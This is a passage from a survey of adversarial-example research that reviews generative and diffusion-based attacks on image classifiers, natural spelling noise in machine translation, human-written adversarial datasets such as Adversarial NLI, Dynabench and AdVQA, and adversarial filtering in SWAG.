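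The search has to go further to fool a better classifier, and the sentences it finds are less natural. The method therefore gives its worst examples for the models that people would most want to test. Human judges found 81% of the sentences made against the LSTM similar to the originals, but only 58% of those made against TreeLSTM.

### Whether the right answer stays the same

The definition requires the classifier's answer to change but does not require the true label to stay the same. In another example against TreeLSTM, the premise is that a man walks among large trees, and the hypothesis "The man is lost in the woods" is neutral. The search changed the hypothesis to "The man is lost in a bed", and TreeLSTM switched to contradiction. Zhao and colleagues list this as a successful attack, but the new answer looks right, because a man walking among trees is not in a bed.

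Their photographs have the same problem. To make a classifier label a church as a tower, the method sometimes sharpened the roof and sometimes turned a tree into a tower. The classifier was only 71.3% accurate, and when its original answer was wrong, the new answer may be a correction.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small changes preserve the class, and that large ones can change it. They note that noise attacks make the same assumption. A tight enough norm bound makes the assumption safe, but $\Delta z$ is however far the search must go to find an adversarial example. This distance is still a norm, applied to the generator's input instead of to pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues objected that closeness on this measure does not guarantee the same meaning.

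The text results support that objection. If the vectors follow a standard normal distribution, two unrelated 100-entry vectors are typically about 14 apart. TreeLSTM's average $\Delta z$ of 0.26 is less than 2% of that distance, yet people judged only slightly more than half of the sentences in their sample to be similar to the originals.

It is also unclear how *likely* these inputs are. The search minimises the distance from $I(x)$ without calculating the probability of the result. It relies on the generator to produce only plausible outputs, which depends on how well the generator has learned the data. Perturbing a sentence about a man playing an electric guitar on stage gave "A man is playing with an elephant", which is grammatical but not a typical caption. The questions in the human study were about grammar and handwriting, so the evidence is stronger for fluency than for likelihood.

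### Putting the true label into the definition

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, removed the starting image. They argued that an attacker need not deface an existing stop sign and could manufacture a new one, in a different size or font, that people still recognise. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any member of

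$$\{x\in\mathcal{O} : o(x)\neq f(x)\}$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of images that look realistic to people and $o(x)$ is the label that people would give. This makes validity part of the definition. It also means that someone has to find out what people would say, because there is no labelled original nearby to borrow a label from.

Their generator takes an intended label $y_s$ as well as a random vector. To make a classifier answer $y_t$ instead, they look for the $z$ that minimises

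$$-\log f(y_t\mid G(z,y_s))+\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max(|z_i-z_i^0|-\varepsilon,0)-\lambda_2\log c(y_s\mid G(z,y_s))$$

The $f$ term rewards fooling the target, and the $c$ term rewards images that a separate classifier $c$ still assigns to the intended class. The sum in the middle keeps each of the $m$ entries of $z$ close to its value in the random starting vector $z^0$. It resembles the old distance limit, but its purpose is to stop every search from ending at the same image. *AT-GAN* (2019) objects that a correct answer from $c$ cannot ensure that an image looks realistic to a person. Song and colleagues did not rely on $c$ for this; they had five paid workers label each image and took the majority vote.

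The attack got past defences designed for small perturbations. One defended network came with a mathematical proof that, for 94.2% of MNIST test images, no change of up to 0.1 per pixel could cause an error. For each digit, Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images that this network misclassified, and people assigned 88.8% of all these images to the intended digit. This result is consistent with the proof, which covers only small changes to given images. The attack also succeeded 84% to 91% of the time against adversarially trained networks on digits, house numbers and faces.

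Every image in the 88.8% test had already fooled the network, so the figure measures validity, meaning the share of images that people read as the intended digit. Validity was lowest for the digit 1, at 57.3%, so more than four in ten of the supposed errors on 1s were images that people did not read as a 1.

People could also often tell the generated digits from real ones, picking out the generated digit in 76.8% of pairs in one test, where guessing would give 50%. They detected noise attacks 92.9% of the time when the noise was strong enough to succeed about as often as the generated digits. Many of the generated digits were therefore valid but not convincing samples of the data. Six-sevenths of the images aimed at an adversarially trained network fooled it and kept their label, but they transferred poorly, and five other networks still classified between 77% and 95% of these valid images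 correctly.

### Text without a starting sentence

For text, Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022) also dropped latent distance in *NaturalAdversaries*. They instead asked people whether a text was coherent, well formed and likely to have been written by a human. These judgments are closer to a measure of likelihood than a grammar test is, but they still measure readers' impressions of a text rather than how often such texts occur.

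They first use an attribution method to score how much each word in a text contributed to a classifier's decision. They then train GPT-2, an early language model, to write a text from a few of that text's influential words and the classifier's label. To attack the classifier, they give GPT-2 the influential words with the opposite label. For instance, if "women" and "like" usually push a classifier towards "hateful", GPT-2 is prompted to use them in a harmless text. Workers then decide the true label of each new text.

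Gabriel and colleagues compared two versions of their method with TextFooler, which swaps in synonyms, and HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose replacement words. For hate speech, people judged 73% of the texts from the gradient-based version natural, against 53% for TextFooler and 27% for HotFlip. For natural language inference, the figures were 89%, 57% and 64%, in the same order.

The more natural texts fooled the target less often. TextFooler's success rate was 69% on hate speech and 57% on inference, compared with 21% and 27% for the gradient-based version. Some of that gap may reflect how much freedom each method has, but it is consistent with the drop in TextFooler's success rate after Morris and colleagues tightened its standards. On a classifier that the attacks had not targeted, the inference gap nearly closed, to 46% against 42%, so TextFooler's advantage was partly specific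 to its target.

Fine-tuning the hate-speech classifier on 150 of the gradient-based examples raised its score on a separate test suite from 55.01 to 56.69, compared with 55.92 for HotFlip's examples and 55.59 for TextFooler's. On the inference task, no method changed the score by more than 0.13 points. The evidence that natural examples make better training data is therefore a gain of less than two points on one task.

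### Diffusion models and the set definition

From 2023 on, most image methods replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps to produce a picture, usually guided by a text prompt. In *AdvDiffuser*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) argued that a fixed norm budget does not match how people perceive changes, so they steered the denoising steps instead. Their attack succeeded almost every time against leading robust models, according to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026).

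In *SD-NAE*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used the image generator Stable Diffusion, which represents each word in a prompt as a list of numbers. They adjusted the numbers for the class name until the resulting picture fooled a classifier, and presented this as a way to synthesise natural adversarial examples instead of collecting them from real images.

Haque, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum*, state the definition that this literature commonly uses:

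$$A=\{x\in S : O(x)\neq F(x)\}$$

$F(x)$ is the classifier's prediction and $O(x)$ is the true label. The definition has the same form as the 2018 definition of unrestricted examples and differs only in the set $S$. Haque and colleagues describe $S$ as all images that "naturally occur and are realistic to human observers". Read strictly, this excludes the images that these methods produce, because synthetic images do not occur naturally, even when they are realistic.

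The definition also leaves out likelihood. An image is either in $S$ or not, so a rare scene counts as much as a common one. Every ordinary test error on a correctly labelled photograph then qualifies, and *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way. *VENOM* (2025) treats natural adversarial examples as a subset of unrestricted ones, whereas *NatADiff* also places them in the norm-bounded set, as images with zero perturbation. This works only because its norm-bounded definition does not require the model to classify the original correctly. Song and colleagues' definition does, so under it a photograph that a model already misclassifies need not be a perturbation-based example.

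Keeping the label fixed remained difficult. Haque and colleagues found that *SD-NAE* images drifted away from their class as optimisation went on. Their own method stops adjusting the prompt once the classifier fails, then changes the pixels directly within an $L_\infty$ limit. They report a misclassification rate of 79%, but the final images fall outside the definition they quote because they contain calculated noise.

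A common technique, used in the 2024 method AdvDiff, adds the classifier's gradient to each denoising step, which can also introduce noise unnoticed. Collins and colleagues found that pictures made with and without the gradient looked almost identical, so adding it amounted to a small perturbation. To counter this, they averaged the classifier's output over transformed copies of the picture, which weakens fine-grained noise. They also steered the generator towards a prompt naming both classes, such as "banana and burger", on the theory that natural errors often arise when a picture contains features of the wrong class.

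Pictures made this way against ResNet-50 fooled nine classifiers, including ResNet-50 itself, 68.2% of the time on average, compared with 45.7% for AdvDiff's technique and 17.6% for projected gradient descent. These pictures transferred much better than the 2018 digits, but some of that transfer may come from the generator. When AdvDiff's technique aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, its pictures fooled other classifiers between 26% and 40% of the time, whichever network they were made against. This suggests that many Stable Diffusion pictures are hard to classify, or do not show the requested object, even without an attack. Also, if a picture shows both a burger and a banana, labeling it "banana" is not clearly an error.

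Collins and colleagues also measured how closely their pictures resembled ImageNet-A, the 2019 collection of real photographs that fool classifiers. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images using a network's internal features and is lower for more similar sets. Ordinary photographs scored 94.7. The pictures that transferred best from ResNet-50 scored 95.9, so they were no closer to ImageNet-A than ordinary photographs. A version aimed at random wrong classes scored 77.3, but its images were of lower quality. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that visible artefacts also inflated that version's success rate against the largest network tested.

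### Prompts in ordinary language

In *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) searched over readable words because a changed list of numbers does not show what confused the classifier. Their prompt template describes an animal, with slots for number, colour, appearance, gesture, background, weather and viewing angle. A genetic algorithm fills the slots, sends the prompts to the image generator Midjourney, and recombines the prompts whose images most often fool a classifier.

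In tests with ten kinds of animal, ResNet-101 misclassified 84.7% of the pictures generated from the chosen prompts, 36.5% of those from random words, and 4.1% of those from plain prompts such as "generate an image of dog". The difference between random and plain prompts shows that unusual scenes account for a good part of the effect, even without a search. Among the most successful prompts, 61.0% included "green", 53.3% "stretching" and 46.3% "foggy".

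These prompts are in ordinary English, but many describe scenes that are unlikely under any distribution of photographs, such as a green horse wearing glasses. The generator may also fail to draw the animal. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues added a term rewarding pictures that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, rates as close to the animal's name. Ten volunteers scored how clearly the pictures showed the right animal, from 1 to 10. The average was 8.1 with the term and 3.3 without it. A search that rewards errors alone can therefore produce many pictures with doubtful labels.

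Zhu and colleagues then tested the words on real photographs, a test that most of this literature lacks. ResNet-101 misclassified 42% of 50 photographs found by searching Google for phrases such as "A cat is stretching" and "A horse in a foggy day", compared with 14% of 50 found with random words. The samples are small, but the gap is too large for chance alone to explain. At least some of the weaknesses found with generated pictures therefore also exist in real photographs.

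Newer models have trouble with such pictures too. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the attack with a different generator, using prompts like "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". CLIP models classified only 38.25% of the resulting pictures correctly, even though the search had rewarded pictures that CLIP rated close to the right animal. SigLIP2, a newer model of the same general type, did better.

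Image editors now let attacks start from a real photograph again. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) uses a vision-language model to propose three edits to the photograph in plain words: a new background, different weather, and a different material or colour. An image editor makes the edits, and the program scores each one by subtracting the classifier's confidence in the right class from its highest confidence in any wrong class. The language model then refines the best edit, while the program tries combining edits and keeps any combination that raises the score. The attack fooled ResNet-50 on 94.1% of photographs after about nine queries on average, and the most resistant of eight classifiers on 77.9%.

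The same language model proposes the edits and checks whether the result is plausible and still shows the same object. Automatic checks of meaning have proved unreliable for text, and changing an object's colour can change its correct label, since ImageNet has separate classes for red and grey foxes. Some of the examples counted as successes may therefore be invalid.

Song, Go and Jung also applied the successful edits, unchanged, to 21,500 other photographs of the same classes. On average, eleven classifiers misclassified 42% to 44% of the edited photographs, compared with 27% to 31% for edits from an unguided search. They take this as evidence of reusable weaknesses, such as a kind of weather that makes many models misclassify one class. But these rates include photographs that a classifier would have got wrong without the edit. They also count a class as zero if the original search found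 no successful edit for it, which puts the unguided search at a disadvantage. Error rates on the same photographs before editing would show how much the edits contributed.

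## Natural in the sense of written by people

Zhao, Dua and Singh called an input natural if it resembled the training data, even when a network had generated it. Other researchers have used the word for any input that a person wrote, even if it is not fluent or likely.

People write text that makes models fail both by accident and on purpose. A test built from misspellings involves no adversary, because the people who made them weren't trying to fool a model. A worker paid to fool a classifier is an adversary, but has no norm bound and can write anything as long as other people agree on the right answer. Text that fools models by accident is therefore better evidence about ordinary use, while text written to fool them shows how easily a person can find a failure.

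### Spelling mistakes in translation

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (November 2017), Belinkov and Bisk tested translation systems on mistakes that people had made. They had no collection of misspelt sentences with translations, so they gathered single-word errors and inserted them into clean text. The French errors came from Wikipedia's edit histories, which preserve both the error and its correction. The German errors came from Wikipedia revisions and a corpus of language learners' writing, and the Czech errors came from essays by non-native speakers in which annotators had marked the mistakes.

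From these sources they built a table for each language, listing the wrong forms that people had written for each correct word, about 2.6 per word. In transcripts of TED talks, they then replaced every word that appeared in the table with one of its wrong forms, chosen at random. The German table covered only 1,344 words, but common words recur so often that it changed 40% of the words in the test set. The figures for French and Czech were 41% and 51%.

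So the individual mistakes are natural, but hardly anyone misspells two words in five. The sentences are therefore unnatural, and the results apply to very noisy text.

Belinkov and Bisk compared these errors with four kinds of synthetic noise, three of which appear below. Scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. CharCNN represents each word using its letters, while Nematus splits words into common fragments.

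| Translation into English | Clean | Natural errors | Two letters swapped | Keyboard typos | All letters scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.54 | 17.42 | 10.52 | 8.26 | 1.71 |
| German, charCNN | 34.79 | 14.02 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 |
| German, Nematus | 34.22 | 10.68 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Czech, charCNN | 25.99 | 10.20 | 6.56 | 7.13 | 1.50 |
| Czech, Nematus | 29.65 | 11.88 | 2.94 | 1.41 | 0.66 |

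Natural errors did the least damage, but the comparison is uneven. The keyboard noise put a typo in every word and the swaps altered every word of four letters or more, while the natural errors left roughly half or more of the words unchanged.

Spell-checking recovered only part of the loss. Google Translate's score on German fell from 38.7 to 18.6 with natural errors and rose to 25.0 when Google's spell checker corrected the text first. In Czech, where the checker often offered a long list of possible forms, accepting its first suggestion made the score slightly worse.

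Training on one kind of noise did not protect against another. The French charCNN scored 17.42 on natural errors after training on clean text, 16.63 after training on scrambled words and 16.86 after training on keyboard typos. Training on natural errors raised that score to 36.00, but lowered the score on keyboard typos from 8.26 to 6.61 and on clean text from 42.54 to 28.77. Training on a mixture of all three worked best overall, with scores of 31.77 on natural errors, 35.25 on typos and 36.97 on clean text.

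A sample of about 40 German errors helps explain why synthetic training failed. Roughly a third were phonetic spellings, such as "Tud" for "Tut", and another third left out letters. None of the synthetic methods produced either kind. The gains from training on natural errors may not hold for new misspellings, because the training and test errors came from the same table and the model had probably seen most of the test misspellings before.

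Better synthetic noise seems to help. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that training on a mixture of artificial errors recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU lost to natural misspellings. With the heaviest natural noise, the German score rose from 12.49 to 23.34. The same training made no significant difference on MTNT, a separate test of translating noisy text, so the benefit may be limited to spelling.

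### Writing until the model fails

For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid people to look for a model's mistakes in natural language inference. A writer receives a short passage and a label, such as "definitely correct", and writes a hypothesis that fits the label. The model immediately predicts a label, and the writer sees how much probability it gave to each option. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.

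When the model was wrong, the writer suggested why, and two other people checked the label. If they didn't both agree with the writer, a third person broke the tie, and the example was dropped if the writer and the checkers still disagreed. In threat-model terms, writers could see the model's probabilities, could change the whole hypothesis but not the passage, and earned a bonus for each error that the checkers confirmed.

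One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The writer's hypothesis was that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the chanting, but the model classified the hypothesis as "neutral".

After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a new model on the examples collected so far and repeated the process with new passages. In the second and third rounds, they picked the model for each turn at random from several trained copies, so that writers could not rely on the quirks of one. The training data include attempts that failed to fool the model, but the test sets contain only examples confirmed to have fooled it.

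| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that writers tried to fool | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, retrained |
| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction and others |
| Attempts that were confirmed errors | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |
| Average tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Test accuracy: BERT, ordinary data | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary data | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
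| RoBERTa, all rounds added | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| XLNet, all rounds added | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa, all rounds added, passage hidden | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

The model became harder to fool between the first two rounds, but part of that improvement came from replacing BERT with RoBERTa, a stronger network. The change between the second and third rounds is more informative because RoBERTa was retrained rather than replaced. Retraining lowered the confirmed error rate on Wikipedia passages from 8.07% to 6.92%, though the overall rate rose slightly because the third round added other kinds of text.

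BERT scored zero on the first test set because the set consists entirely of BERT's errors. RoBERTa's low scores have a similar cause. When trained on ordinary data, it scored 25.4% and 22.1% on rounds built from the errors of closely related models, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three labels. Because the examples were selected this way, these scores don't show that RoBERTa is worse than guessing at the task in general.

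The ranking of models also depends on which model the writers were trying to fool. When trained on all the data, RoBERTa beat XLNet, another network from the same period, by about six points on examples written to fool BERT, but it did worse than XLNet on both rounds written to fool RoBERTa.

The last row of the table shows that the writers left spurious cues of their own. In the later rounds, a RoBERTa model given no passages scored within three points of one that had them. Another model given no passages, trained only on the older datasets, scored close to chance, so the cues came from the new data. Nie and colleagues mention negation as a possible cue, since people may use it more when writing contradictions. The loop discourages cues that the current model already exploits, but writers can still introduce others.

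### Dynabench and later scores

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this procedure into a public website. The site began with natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Anyone could try to fool a current model, other people checked the results, and researchers could use the new examples to train the next model. For each task, between 33% and 44% of the examples were confirmed model errors, but the rates are hard to compare because the interfaces and models differed.

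The hate speech project hired and trained analysts instead of relying on online workers. It retrained its model after each of four rounds, and the final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate suite of diagnostic tests that shares some authors with Dynabench. That score is better evidence of improvement than a lower error rate in the loop, because HateCheck's examples did not come from the loop.

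Kiela and colleagues accept that the procedure risks producing unnatural data, because online workers aren't representative of the public and trying to beat a model is not ordinary communication. In the sentiment project, the researchers reduced the problem by having workers edit sentences from real reviews, which produced more varied language than writing from scratch. Human authorship alone still did not make the examples typical of what people write.

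They also acknowledge that writers may concentrate on the weaknesses of one model, and suggest using several different networks and keeping the tests from earlier rounds. Another objection is cost, since an Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for a checked SNLI example. Kiela and colleagues hoped that harder tests would last long enough to justify the expense.

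Larger language models also struggled with Adversarial NLI at first. GPT-3, given only a few examples in its prompt, scored barely above chance. Researchers have since reported high scores for much smaller models. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning What to Fail On* that further training raised RoBERTa-base's score from 75.04% to 80.95%. These figures probably come from a different test set-up, since the larger RoBERTa of Nie and colleagues averaged only 53.7% with all three rounds in its training data. None of these scores describes the leading models of late 2026, which are far more capable.

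### Questions about photographs

In 2021, two groups applied the loop to visual question answering. Writers looked at ordinary, unedited photographs and tried to ask questions that the model would get wrong, so only the question was adversarial.

In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues had workers try to fool the model that won a 2020 competition. Workers asked it questions about a photograph until it made a mistake or they had made at least ten attempts. Other workers checked that the model's answer was wrong and that the question could be answered from the photograph but not without it. Ten more people then answered the question. Of the 208,932 questions asked, 36.17% produced confirmed errors, and workers needed about five tries to find one. The final dataset, AdVQA, contains 46,807 of these questions.

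One question was about the brand of a television. The right answer was LG, but three models answered Sony or Samsung. Another question was about how many cartoon drawings were on a cat's tie. There were four, but no model's answer was higher than two.

| Score | Ordinary questions (VQA v2) | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.78 | 89.01 |
| The model that writers tried to fool | 73.58 | 13.89 |
| The same design, trained separately | 69.81 | 30.02 |
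| M4C, which can read text in pictures | 67.66 | 36.57 |
| BERT, given only the question | 43.59 | 30.24 |
| Most common answer for each question type | – | 31.86 |

The separately trained copy scored 16 points higher than the original opponent, so much of the opponent's very low score probably comes from selecting its particular mistakes. But the copy still did no better than giving the most common answer for each type of question, which suggests that the models share weaknesses. Some of the remaining errors may be disputes over the right answer, since people scored only 89.01.

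For *Adversarial VQA*, Li, Lei and colleagues collected questions in three rounds and retrained the models after each. Writers had up to five tries to fool a model, and each question went to one of three models at random. The first two rounds used photographs from the web, and the last added film stills and user-generated pictures. Nine other people answered each question that had fooled a model, and the researchers removed a question if the answers did not agree and too few of them were confident. The dataset has 243,000 questions about 37,900 images.

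Writers needed only 1.6 tries on average to fool the model, and retraining did not make their work harder. The confirmed error rate was 35.2% in the first round, 49.0% in the second and 34.4% in the third. One of the networks, UNITER-B, scored 72.70 on ordinary questions and 18.81 on the adversarial ones. Adding all three rounds to its training data raised the adversarial score only to 24.10. Similar retraining had roughly doubled RoBERTa's accuracy on the later rounds of Adversarial NLI.

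One possible reason is that if a model can't make out the relevant objects, more questions about them may not help much. In samples from each round, the share of questions that required counting grew from 23.3% to 35.3%, and others required reading small text or recognising partly hidden objects.

Li and colleagues also tried automatic attacks on the questions. TextFooler's synonym swaps caused errors in 1.4% of cases after an average of 39.5 tries, and the sentence rewriting of Ribeiro and colleagues did so in 11.6%. People succeeded with 38.1% of their questions, but they had an easier task because they could ask about anything in the picture, while the programs had to keep the meaning of an existing question. The programs also sometimes changed the right answer, for example by treating "window" and "skylight" as interchangeable when the photograph showed only one.

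Both groups credit earlier research on text. Li and colleagues write, "Our work is inspired by ANLI" (Adversarial NLI), and adopt its procedure by name. Sheng and colleagues write that this kind of data collection "has been explored in NLP", and list work on inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. They collected their data on Dynabench, and Kiela co-wrote Adversarial NLI, Dynabench and AdVQA. Text research therefore clearly influenced both groups, but this doesn't establish a similar influence on work about images alone.

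Sheng and colleagues offer extra examples to show that their questions are natural despite their variety. In their supplementary material, Li and colleagues use "naturally-collected" only for the ordinary questions of VQA v2 and recommend reporting both scores.

### Whether the examples make better training data

Training on human-written adversarial examples improves scores on similar examples. Nie and colleagues replaced part of RoBERTa's ordinary training data with the same amount of adversarial data. Accuracy on held-out examples rose from 45.1% to 72.6% for the first round and from 27.1% to 42.0% for the third. Accuracy on SNLI barely changed, from 92.5% to 92.3%, so the adversarial data did not bring a general improvement.

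Scores on some separate tests did improve. When Nie and colleagues added all three rounds to RoBERTa's training data, its score on a numerical reasoning test rose from 62.1% to 80.6%, while its results on negation hardly changed. Many writers had used numbers and dates to fool the models, so the benefit may depend on which weaknesses the writers covered.

These comparisons use datasets collected at different times from different texts. To isolate the effect of having a model in the loop, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned 741 question writers to fool BERT, to fool another network called ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model present. All three groups worked from the same passages for the same base pay, and the adversarial groups also received 15 cents for each question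 that fooled the model.

The researchers then built training sets of equal size. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT, another contained a random sample of all the questions written by people trying to fool it, and a third contained questions written by the group without a model. The table gives the percentage of answers that RoBERTa got exactly right after training on each set. The original questions come from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries.

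| Training questions | Test: questions that fooled BERT | Test: questions written without a model | Test: original questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 49.2 | 67.9 | 41.4 |
| All attempts to fool BERT, sampled | 48.0 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| Written without a model | 42.9 | 74.4 | 51.0 |

Training on adversarial questions improved performance on other adversarial questions. It also raised RoBERTa's scores by 6 to 9 points on three adversarial test sets from an earlier project. But on 12 other question-answering datasets, training on adversarial questions usually produced worse results than training on ordinary ones. Adding the original training data did not reverse that pattern.

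The first two rows separate the effect of writing adversarially from the effect of keeping only the questions that BERT failed. The full range of attempts gave nearly the same gain on adversarial questions, with almost no loss on the original ones, so most of the loss came from discarding the questions that BERT could answer. Discarding them may also have concentrated mistakes in the data, because a wrongly marked answer could count as a success for the writer, and other people checked only about 20% of the questions.

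A possible reply is that a single round is too short. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) considers what would happen if collection continued for years while the model kept improving. Because a full trial would be too expensive, it proposes many small rounds, up to 20, on the same few passages, and compares writers facing an updated model, an unchanging model or no model. The idea is that successive rounds could eventually cover most of the task's difficulties.

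That design can show whether the loop covers those passages better than ordinary writing does. The claim that a larger version would do the same for language inference in general is an extrapolation. Kaushik and colleagues found losses on different kinds of text, so success on a fixed set of passages would not remove them. The safest course is to train on a mixture of adversarial and ordinary data and test on both, as Kiela and colleagues recommend.

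### Replacing the writers with models

Language models can now both write and check adversarial examples. In Kazoom and colleagues' system, a language model uses similar labelled examples to write new hypotheses for a given premise. The system keeps only those that the target model gets wrong and that three other models all label as intended. It groups these failures by type, such as errors over negation or numbers, and learns which groups to use for retraining by measuring their effect on validation data.

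This raised RoBERTa-base from 88.48% to 92.60% on SNLI and from 54.67% to 71.99% on MultiNLI, a broader inference dataset. The MultiNLI baseline was very low, since the larger RoBERTa of Nie and colleagues had already reached about 91%. Requiring three models to agree also limits what the system can find. It keeps examples that fool the target but not the judges, so it discards any valid example that exposes a weakness the judges share with the target.

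Automatically written tests have a similar problem with validity. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to write test questions, including some meant to be adversarial, and removed those that were ambiguous, wrongly answered or otherwise unusable. It removed between 3.5% and 14.1% of the questions, depending on the model that wrote them. Models that wrote more unusable questions tended to produce tests that were worse at separating strong systems from weak ones (correlation −0.62). With only six models, this is weak evidence, but it fits the concern that some apparently hard tests are faulty.

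Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, stop looking for outright failures. Their program combines requests with added difficulties, such as a length limit or a persuasive objection, and estimates how often the model passes the resulting test. If $\hat p$ is the estimated pass rate, the search maximises

$$r(\hat p)=1-2\lvert \hat p-0.5\rvert$$

This reward is highest when the model passes half the time and zero when it always passes or always fails. A question the model passes half the time helps locate the limit of its ability, whereas one it always fails shows only that the question is too hard for it. To compare models, Wang and colleagues use the answers of nine reference models to place the questions on a common difficulty scale. This avoids the below-chance scores of Adversarial NLI, but the questions are no longer natural in the sense of being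 written by people.

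## Adversarial filtering of text datasets

Starting in 2018, researchers built whole datasets by discarding examples, using models to choose most of what to discard. They wanted to remove spurious cues, which had been found to be common in the datasets of the time. Kaushik and colleagues later found that discarding the questions a model could answer made the remaining ones worse as general training data.

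### Labels that one sentence gives away

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on SNLI after removing every premise. Whether a hypothesis follows from a premise can't be determined without seeing the premise, so the classifier should have done little better than always choosing the most common label, which scores 34.3%. It scored 67.0%, even though it treated each hypothesis as an unordered collection of words and two-word phrases. On MultiNLI, a broader inference dataset, the same kind of classifier scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label.

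The clues came from the habits of the workers who wrote the hypotheses. To write something certainly true, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". To write something that might be true, they added a purpose or a reason. To write something false, they often used a negation or described somebody sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their example of a true sentence about two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors". Gururangan and colleagues call these spurious cues annotation artifacts.

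To find the words responsible, they compared how often a word $w$ and a label $c$ occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Pointwise mutual information is positive when a word appears with a label more often than chance predicts. Even the words most strongly associated with a label were fairly rare, so the classifier must have combined many small clues. Hypothesis length was another clue. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

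Accuracy on SNLI therefore depends both on comparing the two sentences and on recognising how workers phrase each kind of answer. To separate these abilities, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into "easy" pairs, which the classifier without premises got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. DIIN, one of the best models of the time, scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The easy pairs made up two-thirds of the test set, so they dominated the average. But the hard score probably understates the model's ability to compare sentences, because the phrasing in many hard pairs suggests the wrong label.

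The hard set is a simple case of adversarial filtering, which builds a dataset by using models to discard the examples they solve. The filter model, whose results decide which examples stay, is the classifier that isn't given the premises. The hard set keeps only the examples this classifier gets wrong, which makes it a failure screen, the strictest form of the method. The hope is that models can't do well on the remaining examples by using the same cues as the filter model.

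Gururangan and colleagues doubted that filtering a training set this way would remove the cues. If a program removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word appears mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a cue for those. Models also learn real facts about meaning from easy pairs, such as that a dog is an animal. They pointed out that the fault lies in how often each kind of example occurs, not in any single example. They therefore suggested balancing cues across the labels instead of deleting the examples that contain them.

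### SWAG and its replaceable wrong answers

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the name "adversarial filtering" and a method that discards wrong answers instead of whole questions. The dataset has 113,000 sentence-completion questions. Each gives the start of a scene from a video caption and four possible continuations, and the right one is what came next in the real caption. For example, one question starts with a woman on a stage sitting down at a piano, and in the right continuation she nervously sets her fingers on the keys.

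The three wrong endings have to come from somewhere, and people who write wrong answers leave artifacts. Zellers and colleagues generated them by machine and let a filter model choose among them:

1. A language model writes 1,023 different endings for each caption, and the program assigns nine of them to it.
2. The program randomly puts 80% of the captions in a training part and 20% in a test part. On the training part, the filter model learns to tell real endings from generated ones.
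3. For each caption in the test part, the program looks for assigned endings that the filter model rates as less convincing than the real one. It swaps two of these for unused endings that the filter model rates more highly.
4. The program makes a new random split, trains the filter model again and repeats the swaps until the filter model's accuracy stops falling.

The filter model combined four small networks that used stylistic features: an ending's length and how predictable its words were, which words it contained, short runs of neighbouring words, and the order of common words and parts of speech. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance.

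Paid workers then saw the real ending mixed with five of the surviving generated ones, marked any gibberish, and picked the best two. The researchers kept a question only if the worker's picks included the real ending, which happened 73.7% of the time. When a worker preferred a generated ending, the researchers sometimes made an extra training question from that case. Most questions were checked by only one worker, and the dataset cost $23,000.

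The result fits a formal definition that Zellers and colleagues give. A dataset $D$ of $N$ examples is adversarial for a model $f$ if this average loss is high:

$$I(D,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(f_{\theta_i^*},(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ stands for the parameters the model learns from every example except number $i$. The model therefore fails on new examples even though they come from the same source as its training data. In Jia and Liang's test, by contrast, the added sentences appeared only at test time.

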